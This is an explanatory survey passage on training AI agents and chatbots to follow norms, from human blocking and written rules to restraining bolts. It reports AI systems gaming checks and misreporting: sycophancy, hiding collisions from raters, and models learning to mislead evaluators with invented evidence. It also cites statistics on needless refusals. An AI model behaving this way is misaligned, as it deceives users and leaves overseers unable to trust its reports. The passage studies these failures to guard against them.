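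These p-values compare ten test drives of the best model from each method. They give little indication of how much the results would vary between raters, because one person gave the main set of answers. A second person later labelled the same 600 pairs for DROPJ. The car trained on her labels also stayed off the grass entirely and scored 2,086 on average, about a quarter below the 2,800 of the agent trained on the game's own reward. Among the pairs that both raters answered, they disagreed on 2 per cent of those with an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the others.

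The method tolerates errors about style much better than errors about safety. When the researchers corrupted 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still kept off the grass. When the errors were in the safety answers, the method coped to some extent with error rates up to 10 per cent and failed above 15 per cent. Almost everyone agrees on where the grass begins on a racetrack, but raters would disagree far more often about whether a robot came too close to somebody.

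In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the rater also named the most serious fault in each pair, and the researchers gave each type of fault its own label. Lowering the labels for potholes and collisions from 1 to 0.98 made the car almost never touch the grass but hit more potholes and cars. Lowering only the label for grass to 0.98 made it hit no cars and very few potholes but drive on the grass more often. The formula above helps to explain why such small changes mattered, since a label of 1 corresponds to an unlimited gap and a label of 0.98 to a gap of only 3.9.

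Changing the label for one fault also affected how often another occurred. When the label for collisions was much lower, the car was knocked into potholes more often, although the label for potholes hadn't changed. An operator who ranked a robot's norms this way would have to test for such side effects, since a robot that gives less weight to keeping the pavement clear may force people into the cycle lane.

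### Hours, harm and the simulator

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the experiments give a rough idea of what each approach demands:

| | Human time | Harm during training | Reliance on a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking (Saunders and colleagues) | 4.5 hours per game, or 110 days for Pong with an agent that seldom errs | None in two games, 1 death per 10,000 frames in the third | None |
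| ReQueST with contractors (Rahtz and colleagues) | 160 hours of exploring, 10 of judging | Contractors' own falls | For the clips and for every action |
| DROPJ (Kazantzidis and colleagues) | 71 minutes of driving and judging, plus 600 recorded drives | None by the agent, but some deliberate mistakes in the recordings | For the clips and for every action |

Recording takes up most of the human time in both simulator methods. If each of DROPJ's 600 recorded drives took 30 seconds, as the simulated ones did, recording would add five hours to the 71 minutes. A company that already has robots on the street would have an advantage, because its ordinary trips would provide the recordings, but these would include accidents that had already hurt people. Blocking takes more human time per fault as the robot improves, because the remaining faults take longer to appear.

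The simulator methods depend on the world model twice, once when the rater judges a clip and again when the robot plans. In the simple racing game, a crude model was enough. When trained on 25 recorded drives instead of 600, it could barely reproduce a bend, yet DROPJ's car did only slightly worse. With 10, the car was useless. But the rule in that game is visible in every frame, as grey road and green grass, and performance fell sharply when the researchers changed both colours at once. Colour doesn't show whether a robot should give way to someone. That depends on what the other person is about to do, which is what a world model is most likely to get wrong.

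Raters can catch some of these errors. Both of DROPJ's raters skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the simulated road had visible faults. Plausible errors are more dangerous because raters can miss them. If the world model wrongly shows a woman stepping calmly aside for the robot, the rater may reasonably call the clip safe, and the robot will plan on her stepping aside. A Blocker can recognise that the robot is about to drive at someone without predicting whether that person will move. An operator who trained a robot on simulated clips would therefore still have good reason to keep a Blocker running on the street.

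## Writing norms down as rules

Most of the feedback described so far records that a behaviour was bad, but not which norm it broke. An overseer who stops the delivery robot in front of a kerb ramp knows why she did it, but the Blocker receives only the scene and the fact that she intervened. If the Blocker later lets the robot park on a ramp, nobody can tell whether it learned the wrong norm or the right one from too few examples.

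People who have never seen the training data can understand a written rule, such as "Do not stop on a kerb ramp". A disability group can point out that it omits tactile paving. The operator can change it when the council changes its bylaws, without asking raters to judge thousands of clips again. A tester can send the robot past 200 ramps and report how often it broke the rule. The operator can also make the rule mandatory, so that fast deliveries can't make up for breaking it. Whether any of this affects the robot's behaviour depends on who judges the breaches and how their judgments enter the reward.

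### Raters with one rule in front of them

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow must not make threats, give financial advice or claim to have feelings. The researchers based the rules on published work about the harms of language models and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on professional advice.

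In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In the other, each rater received a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. People annotated more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow, according to Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A rule reward model learned to predict the raters' verdicts on rule-breaking. It takes a conversation and the text of a rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule.

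During training, Sparrow's reward was mainly the sum of a predicted preference score and the average of its rule scores, after rescaling to make the two comparable. Averaging makes a rule less than mandatory. A reply that certainly breaks one of 23 rules and keeps the rest still has an average of 22/23, or 0.96. Rescaling may magnify that small drop, but a sufficiently popular reply can still make up for it. When Sparrow chose among finished replies, it used a stricter combination,

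$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply keeps rule $i$. If one of 23 probabilities is 0.01 and the others are 1, this comes to 0.82, and a certain breach would bring it to zero.

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8 per cent of the conversations in which people were trying to make it do so. The rate for ordinary users was presumably lower. The breakdown by rule is more useful than the total or a single harmlessness score, because it shows that Sparrow did better than its untrained predecessor on most rules but not on the ones against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons for these five failures. To protect the raters' well-being, they had collected less data on these rules, and web searches sometimes turned up convincing support for a forbidden answer.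 Many of the people who picked the best replies had also never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded breaches without knowing it.

Raters didn't always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, even after a tutorial. Judging one conversation at a time also misses unfairness that appears only across many. Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make this kind of bias worse.

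### A language model as the judge

Also in 2022, the AI company Anthropic tried training a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles and had a language model apply them.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it would recommend an app. They then prompted it to say what was harmful about its answer and rewrite it, and the new version advised against the idea for privacy and legal reasons. They repeated this with randomly chosen principles and trained a model on the final versions. Next, that model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for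 helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than similarly helpful chatbots trained on human harm labels. The earlier chatbots had learned to dodge difficult questions because raters rewarded evasion. In the new test, crowdworkers were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored a chatbot trained to explain its refusals. The result is therefore partly due to clearer instructions, as well as to the replacement of human harm labels.

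The principles affect the reward only through comparisons between answers, so the judge can't record that both answers are unacceptable. The raters who compared clips had the same limitation. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI object that an instruction to pick the less harmful answer leaves the definition of harm to the model.

Their own method breaks a policy into narrow statements that are either true or false, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the estimates go straight into the reward:

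$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is in most cases the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, researchers rank types of reply. For a request that should be refused under the policy, they rank a brief, polite refusal first, a preachy refusal lower, and a reply that complies last. Software generates examples of each type and adjusts the weights until, as far as possible, every higher-ranked reply scores at least 1 more than every lower-ranked one.

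Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a reply that complies with a dangerous request and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The grader puts the probability of "the reply complies" at 0.95 for one and 0.02 for the other. With this statement alone, the refusal wins by the required margin if

$$(0.5 + 0.02w) - (2.0 + 0.95w) \ge 1,$$

which means a weight of about −2.7 or lower. The weight depends on the helpfulness scores in the examples. If training later finds a dangerous reply with a helpfulness score of 3.5, its total will be about 0.9 against the refusal's 0.4, and the model will learn to give it. This is the same problem as with the robot's fixed penalty for cutting people off, and writing the rule down has not solved it.

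Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which version had written them:

| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the better balance, mostly because they led to fewer needless refusals. The human labels had been hard to get right. The first model trained on them refused every harmless test request because the data had too few examples of bad refusals, and the researchers had to repair it. In another experiment, some raters favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere.

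For a norm without exceptions, however, the right measure is how often a model breaks it, not how good a balance it strikes. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, three automatic checks found forbidden content in 4 to 5 per cent of replies from the model with rule-based rewards and in 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of replies from the model with human labels. If the norm were never to give instructions for violence, an operator might reasonably choose the model with human labels, even though it refuses too often.

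The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged 44 per cent of the statements correctly, and the largest judged 94 per cent. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the technique since it launched GPT-4. The article also says that rules work less well for subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good, and suggests combining them with human feedback. A model could grade whether the robot stopped on a ramp, but a person might still need to judge whether it was considerate.

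### Putting the text into the model's reasoning

With rule-based rewards, only the grader sees the rules, and the model in training has to infer them from its scores. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches the model the text of the rules. Developers give a model a request together with the relevant part of a safety specification, and it writes out its reasoning about the rules before it answers. A second model, also given the specification, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones. They then delete the specification from the remaining examples and train on these, so that the model learns to recall the rules unprompted. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge model that is given the specification, so nobody labels individual answers by hand at either stage.

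The approach makes the wording of the specification more important, and developers now publish long specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by authority and includes some rules that neither users nor businesses building on its models can override. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on the model's judgement.

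Long documents contain conflicts that their authors didn't notice. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, from 2025, describes a search for them. The researchers generated requests that set two legitimate values against each other and gave them to twelve models from several developers. The answers diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases, and such divergence often pointed to a gap or contradiction in the specification. An operator could test the robot's rulebook in a similar way. If several models disagree about whether the robot should back onto a kerb ramp to let a wheelchair pass, the rules on ramps and on giving way probably need another sentence.

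### Duties that begin with a breach

The rule "Never come within half a metre of a person" gives a robot no guidance once somebody has stepped backwards into it. People would then expect the robot to stop until the person has moved away. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only after another has been breached. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. A driver should keep ten metres from the cars ahead and behind, and if the car behind comes closer, she should slow down to leave more room in front. A system that treats the ten-metre rule as unbreakable cannot represent what she should do once it is broken.

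Restraining bolts can represent norms as rules. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) took the name from a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. An authority writes its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "until", and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. The authority can use its own vocabulary, so a council's rules could mention ramps and pedestrians even if the robot navigates by position and speed.

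Rewarding compliance can backfire. Logically, a robot satisfies the rule "If a pedestrian is at the crossing, stop" whenever the crossing is empty, so it could earn rewards by staying on a quiet street. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore penalised breaches instead in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), but they had to find the penalties by trial and error. Their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced this trial and error with a calculation. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as an objective and ranking the objectives.

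The robot's two norms have these breach conditions, in which $\Diamond$ means "at some point", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not":

$$\varphi_1 = \Diamond\,\text{close}, \qquad \varphi_2 = \Diamond(\text{close} \wedge \neg\,\text{stop}).$$

Take the man with the pushchair again. Waiting for the pavement to widen earned the robot 25 points, and squeezing past earned 40. Suppose it can also squeeze past but stop while it is close to him, which costs 10 seconds and leaves 30 points. Let $w_1$ be the penalty for coming close and $w_2$ the penalty for failing to stop. For waiting to beat squeezing past with a stop, $25 > 30 - w_1$, so $w_1$ must be above 5. For stopping to beat barging on, $30 - w_1 > 40 - w_1 - w_2$, so $w_2$ must be above 10. Penalties of 6 and 11 are enough:

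| Behaviour | Points | Breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 25 | none | 25 |
| Squeeze past, stopping when close | 30 | $\varphi_1$ | 24 |
| Squeeze past without stopping | 40 | $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | 23 |

The robot waits. If the man steps back and waiting is no longer possible, it stops, because stopping totals 24 and continuing totals 23. With only the rule about distance, stopping would still total 24 but continuing would total 34, so the robot would continue, because it would have no incentive to comply after it had already broken the rule.

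The algorithm does this for a whole environment. It finds every policy that is optimal under some set of penalties, selects the one that best follows the ranking of norms, and computes the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties minimizes breaches of the top norm first, then of the next norm, and so on.

In the demonstration, a simulated merchant must avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attack him there, give up his goods. The computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods. The gap presumably reflects how much reward the merchant loses by handing over the goods, and it doesn't show which norm matters more. When the layout forced him through one dangerous area, he gave up his goods and then avoided the next one. Because the agent learns the value of each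 norm separately, an operator can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining the agent.

Even on a small grid with two conflicting norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) switched to neural networks and replaced the calculation with a search that tries many combinations of penalties and keeps the one with the best results. They tested it on the video game Pac-Man, where eating ghosts earns points. An unrestrained agent ate about 3.6 ghosts per game, while an agent with a norm against eating them ate 0.005 but scored about 840 points instead of 1,500.

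In a harder test, the agent had to eat a ghost before it reached 100 points, although a lower-ranked norm forbade eating any. It also had to give up a turn after eating each ghost. With the better of two training methods, the agent ate about 1.1 ghosts per game, close to the minimum the norms required, and failed to give up its turn about three times in a thousand games. The unrestrained agents failed more than three times per game. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a duty triggered by a breach, in a game where a program detects every breach without error.

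The researchers also gave up the strict ranking of norms. If avoiding collisions outranks everything, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, just as too heavy a penalty would keep the robot in its depot. Their search therefore accepts slightly more breaches of a higher norm in exchange for far fewer breaches of a lower one. This is sensible, but the earlier proof that the agent respects the ranking no longer applies, and somebody has to decide how to weigh breaches of one norm against breaches of another.

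### How much of the signal is still human

The designs divide the work between people and machines as follows:

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who judges breaches | How verdicts enter the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Researchers | Raters, then a model of their verdicts | Average rule score, added to the preference score |
| Constitutional AI | Researchers | A language model | Through a reward model trained on comparisons |
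| Rule-based rewards | Policy-makers and researchers | A language model | Weighted scores, added directly |
| Deliberative alignment | The developer | A language model with the specification | As the judge's score |
| Restraining bolts | An authority, in formal logic | A program | A separate penalty for each norm |

Constitutional AI used no human labels for harm in training, but people still wrote the principles and many of the harmful prompts, and compared replies for helpfulness. For rule-based rewards, researchers labelled 518 replies to tune the grader's instructions, and the helpfulness model again relied on human judgements. Deciding whether a reply breaks a rule is therefore almost entirely automatic, and most of the human judgement about norms now goes into writing the rules, which gives a few people a great deal of influence. Bai and colleagues call their choice of principles fairly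 ad hoc and think a larger group of stakeholders should revise them.

Restraining bolts can still depend on human verdicts, because they assume the agent has reliable information about which conditions hold at each moment. In Pac-Man, the game provides this information. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that object detection could provide it elsewhere, which would probably work for "close" and "stop". But "obstructing someone" is a judgement, and a robot would need a model trained on people's answers to recognise it.

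OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases. When Anthropic published its 2026 constitution, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. If an AI judge and the model it trains came from the same developer and the same data, they may well misread a rule in the same way, and then no verdict in the training data will contradict that reading. Holding back a modest number of human labels from training would be a cheap way to find such errors.

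### Keeping the letter of a rule

Suppose the operator lets the robot use the cycle lane only when the pavement is blocked. The robot could dawdle behind the man with the pushchair until people bunch up around it, then move into the empty lane. It would never break the rule, but it would make the pavement worse for everyone.

An agent can comply formally with a norm but defeat its purpose, typically by bringing about an exception. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg. In one example, a driverless tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It lingers at a stop to collect more passengers, which earns it more reward, and is then late enough to speed. Some people did something similar during the COVID-19 lockdowns, adopting dogs partly to get round restrictions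 on going out.

Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, but the loophole is in the rule instead of the task reward. Heavier penalties can't close it, because the agent never commits a breach that would incur one. Alcaraz instead has the agent learn how likely each action is to bring an exception into force. Let $Q_D(s, a)$ be 0 if action $a$ in situation $s$ will never lead to the exception and −1 if it certainly will. The agent is responsible for the exception if some other available action $x$ would have made it less likely:

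$$Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).$$

The agent then chooses its actions in a fixed order of priority. It first minimises outright breaches. Among the actions that remain, it avoids using exceptions that it caused, and it considers reward last. The robot would be allowed to use the cycle lane to get around a fallen tree, but not to get around a crowd that had formed because it moved too slowly.

Even this version would wrongly let the robot use the cycle lane to get around the tree when a clear pavement across the road led to the same address. The fullest version therefore also requires the agent to prefer a compliant route to the goal where one exists. It allows exceptions that arise from a legitimate purpose, so a tram may run late because it served a crowded stop, but it should still make up the time by shortening the next stop if it can.

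Alcaraz tested the versions on six small cases. The simplest behaved correctly in four and the fullest in all six, while a policy that maximised reward alone did so in one. The comparison with that policy is not very informative, because in three of its five failures it broke the rule, which any norm-trained agent should avoid. More importantly, Alcaraz wrote both the cases and the definition of correct behaviour that the method implements. The cases also have no randomness, and the fullest version needs someone to mark which states count as reaching a goal. The tests show that the definition can be computed, but on a real pavement it would be much harder to tell who caused a crowd. The method doesn't yet cover two robots that create exceptions for each other.

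The operator could also amend the rule so that the exception applies only to obstructions the robot did not cause. One advantage of written rules is that they are easy to change, but somebody has to notice the trick first. Alcaraz argues that agents that learn from examples of good behaviour shouldn't pick up such tricks, since the examples contain none. Human raters might also object to the dawdling, but only if they watched the whole trip instead of a two-second clip.

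### Checking that the norms are complete

Alcaraz objects more broadly to learning norms from data, whether demonstrations or penalties, because nobody can say exactly what such a system has learned, including which norm it will favour when two conflict. An operator can list the situations in which a robot was tested, but can't read its trained network and confirm that it contains the rule "give way to guide dogs".

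Written rules only partly meet this objection, because a readable list can be incomplete too. Glaese and colleagues emphasise that their 23 rules are not comprehensive and would need substantial expansion before real-world use. In most of these designs, a written rule also affects the agent only through a trained judge model, and how that model applies the rule is as hard to inspect as any other learned norm. People can, however, notice what is missing from a list, which they could not do by reading a reward model's parameters. If a council officer reads the robot's rules and finds nothing about guide dogs, she can ask for a rule to be added and then tested.

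Another reply is to let a system learn from examples but require it to express what it learns in a form people can read, as Alcaraz's proposed pipeline does. Advisors representing different stakeholders argue for and against applying a norm in a given situation, a symbolic program weighs their arguments, and a reinforcement learning agent trains on the verdicts. An algorithm learns the arguments from past decisions and draws them as a graph that shows which facts override others.

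In one trial, the algorithm learned from 200 answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Two versions of the algorithm produced different graphs, each 98.4 per cent accurate on the same test data. In one graph, nothing could outweigh the fact that a group was crossing legally, whereas in the other, the number of children involved could.

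A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either graph, while anyone who read the graphs could see the difference and object to it. But the researchers had recorded only the numbers of people, children and animals, and whether each group was crossing legally, so neither graph could have included a norm about sparing someone in a wheelchair.

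## When an agent wins approval but breaks the norm

Human feedback can fail to make an agent comply with a norm in two ways. The people judging the agent may approve of behaviour they should reject. Or they may judge correctly, but the agent doesn't apply what it learned to a later situation. Suppose the delivery robot stops on a ramp in a shopping centre and blocks a wheelchair. Its raters may have seen it do this before and approved because the wheelchair was outside the camera's view. Or they may have marked down every blocked ramp they saw, but all of them were outdoors, and the robot never learned that the norm applies indoors too. A second camera would help raters see the wheelchair, but it wouldn't teach the robot to keep indoor ramps clear.

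Casper, Davies and colleagues discuss both problems in their widely cited survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They separate difficulties that might be solved by improving the method from those that require other approaches. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, cites the survey for two causes of flattery in chatbots, reward hacking and the difference between training and real use.

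When raters mistakenly approve behaviour that breaks a norm, training will teach the agent to break it, even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. This differs from over-optimisation, in which the agent learns to exploit the reward model's errors in predicting the raters.

### Telling people what they want to hear

A chatbot is sycophantic when it endorses a user's belief against the facts or good sense. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Sharma and colleagues found this in several families of models trained with RLHF, on tasks from factual questions to ethical reasoning. This probably happens because many people like answers that agree with them, so raters sometimes choose such an answer over a correct one, and the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

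Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes the habit stronger. They start from the best policy under the usual penalty for drift, which weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the chatbot agreed with a false belief with probability $p$ before training, that probability changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

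where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is its average over answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is its average over all answers.

Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics will cure his cold and, before training, the chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73 per cent of comparisons, so it scores 1 and the correction scores 0. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30 to 54 per cent. With a weaker penalty, $\lambda = 1/3$, the share reaches 90 per cent, which is higher than the 73 per cent of comparisons in which raters preferred agreement.

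The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the chatbot is already confident of the facts, which gives it some protection. If it initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that rate to 3 per cent with $\lambda = 1$, but still to 17 per cent with $\lambda = 1/3$.

Average scores can mislead a developer about whether training will make the chatbot agree more or less often. Suppose corrections always score 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and one in ten is so charming that it scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5. With a strong penalty, $\lambda = 10$, they fall from 30 to 29 per cent of answers. But with a weaker penalty, $\lambda = 1$, the high scores of the few charming answers raise agreement to 71 per cent. A developer who tested the chatbot before it had drifted far would conclude that sycophancy was declining.

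In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they shifted behaviour in every configuration tried. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the simple antibiotics example, the penalty would be 1, and the chatbot would still agree 30 per cent of the time, as it did before training. Applying the penalty requires some way to tell when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right does no harm.

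In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

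OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

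Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI published no such weights and called its explanation an early assessment. Because several changes took effect at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

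OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It had used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence in testing, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Users may also enjoy being encouraged to make an impulsive decision that they later regret, and in its first statement OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over such problems even when trial users are happy.

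### What the rater cannot see

A rater with no weakness for flattery can still reward the wrong behaviour if part of it is hidden from her. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF teaches an agent in that case. Their rater sees some evidence $o$ of what happened and fills in the rest from her own beliefs. She therefore values the evidence at

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

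where $G(s)$ is the true value of a course of events $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to those events after seeing $o$. If the evidence always depends on events in the same way, then with enough comparisons ordinary RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

In one of their examples, an assistant installing software can keep error messages out of the log. The delivery robot could face a similar choice. Suppose it can take a short cut through a crowded arcade. Half the time it gets through without hitting anyone, which is worth 6, and half the time it knocks into somebody, which is worth −10. Staying out is worth 0. The robot can also switch off its contact sensor before it enters. Then nobody comes to check on the person it hits, so the collision is worth −11.

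The rater sees only the trip log. It records a completed short cut, and it records a collision if the sensor is on. If the log is blank, the robot may have stayed out of the arcade or it may have hidden a collision. A trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden collision at 10 per cent, so she values a blank log at −1.1. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 95 per cent and values it at −10.45. The average values come out like this:

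| Robot's choice | True value | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the arcade | 0 | −1.1 | −10.45 |
| Take the short cut, sensor on | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Take the short cut, sensor off | −2.5 | 2.45 | −2.23 |

The trusting rater's feedback teaches the robot to switch off the sensor and barge through, which is the worst of the three choices, even though she has allowed for some concealment. A clean run earns full credit and a hidden collision reduces the score by only 1.1, so the robot benefits from concealment. It would continue to benefit until she suspected a hidden collision behind more than about 91 per cent of blank logs.

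A suspicious rater doesn't teach the robot the right behaviour either. The rater's feedback favours taking the short cut with the sensor on, so the robot reports its collisions accurately but has far too many of them. The robot should avoid the short cut, but then its log makes the rater suspect that it is hiding collisions.

Lang and colleagues call the trusting rater's result deceptive inflation, in which the policy increases how much she overestimates it and its score improves. They call the suspicious rater's result overjustification, in which the policy makes her underestimate it less but actually does worse. They prove that when RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and would not have selected the best one, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. The theorem extends to DPO.

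The researchers also tried to fix this by including the rater's beliefs in the formula for learning the reward. They tested the corrected method on four versions of their software examples, with a program in place of the rater. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three versions, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information. The robot's log has a similar gap. A clean run looks the same whether the sensor is on or off, so no number of comparisons can show how the rater would value the two separately.

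When the feedback contains enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead only to small errors in the learned values. But an operator would need a fairly accurate model of each rater's beliefs about events she didn't see, which can differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues mention less demanding options, such as combining many judgements based on partial evidence with a few based on complete evidence. For the robot, complete evidence might be street-camera footage of a few trips. The operator could also remove this loophole by fitting a sensor that the robot can't switch off, but only if someone had already identified the loophole.

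### More convincing, but not more correct

Even a rater who has all the evidence may not have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models would learn to exploit this during training. One small language model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve coding problems. The researchers had independent answers for both tasks, so they could check whether the work people approved was correct.

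For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of task and one trained on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For the programs, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

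The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. The training hardly improved correctness in any setting, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a good deal:

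| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

In the first setting, readers went from being right more than half the time before the model was trained to less than half the time afterward. They used the full three minutes in both cases, so they were still trying. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including statistics, sounded more plausible. The trained coding model's programs were tangled and hard to read, so people relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

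These results attracted a lot of attention because Wen and colleagues presented the training as standard practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that it wasn't. In the story task, neither reward model was given the story. The model being trained was given a version so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from it. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

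They fixed the setup that used the general reward model by switching to a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it does not fully explain the original result.

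Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a serious but less damaging flaw. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check long documents either.

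That defence is reasonable for the reward model but not for the model in training, since there was no good reason to make it answer questions about a story it couldn't read. The human evaluations still show that people accepted more wrong answers after the training, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model is able to find the correct answer. They do support a warning close to Lang and colleagues' result, that training will reward convincing fabrications if the judge can't see the facts and the agent has no better way to win approval.

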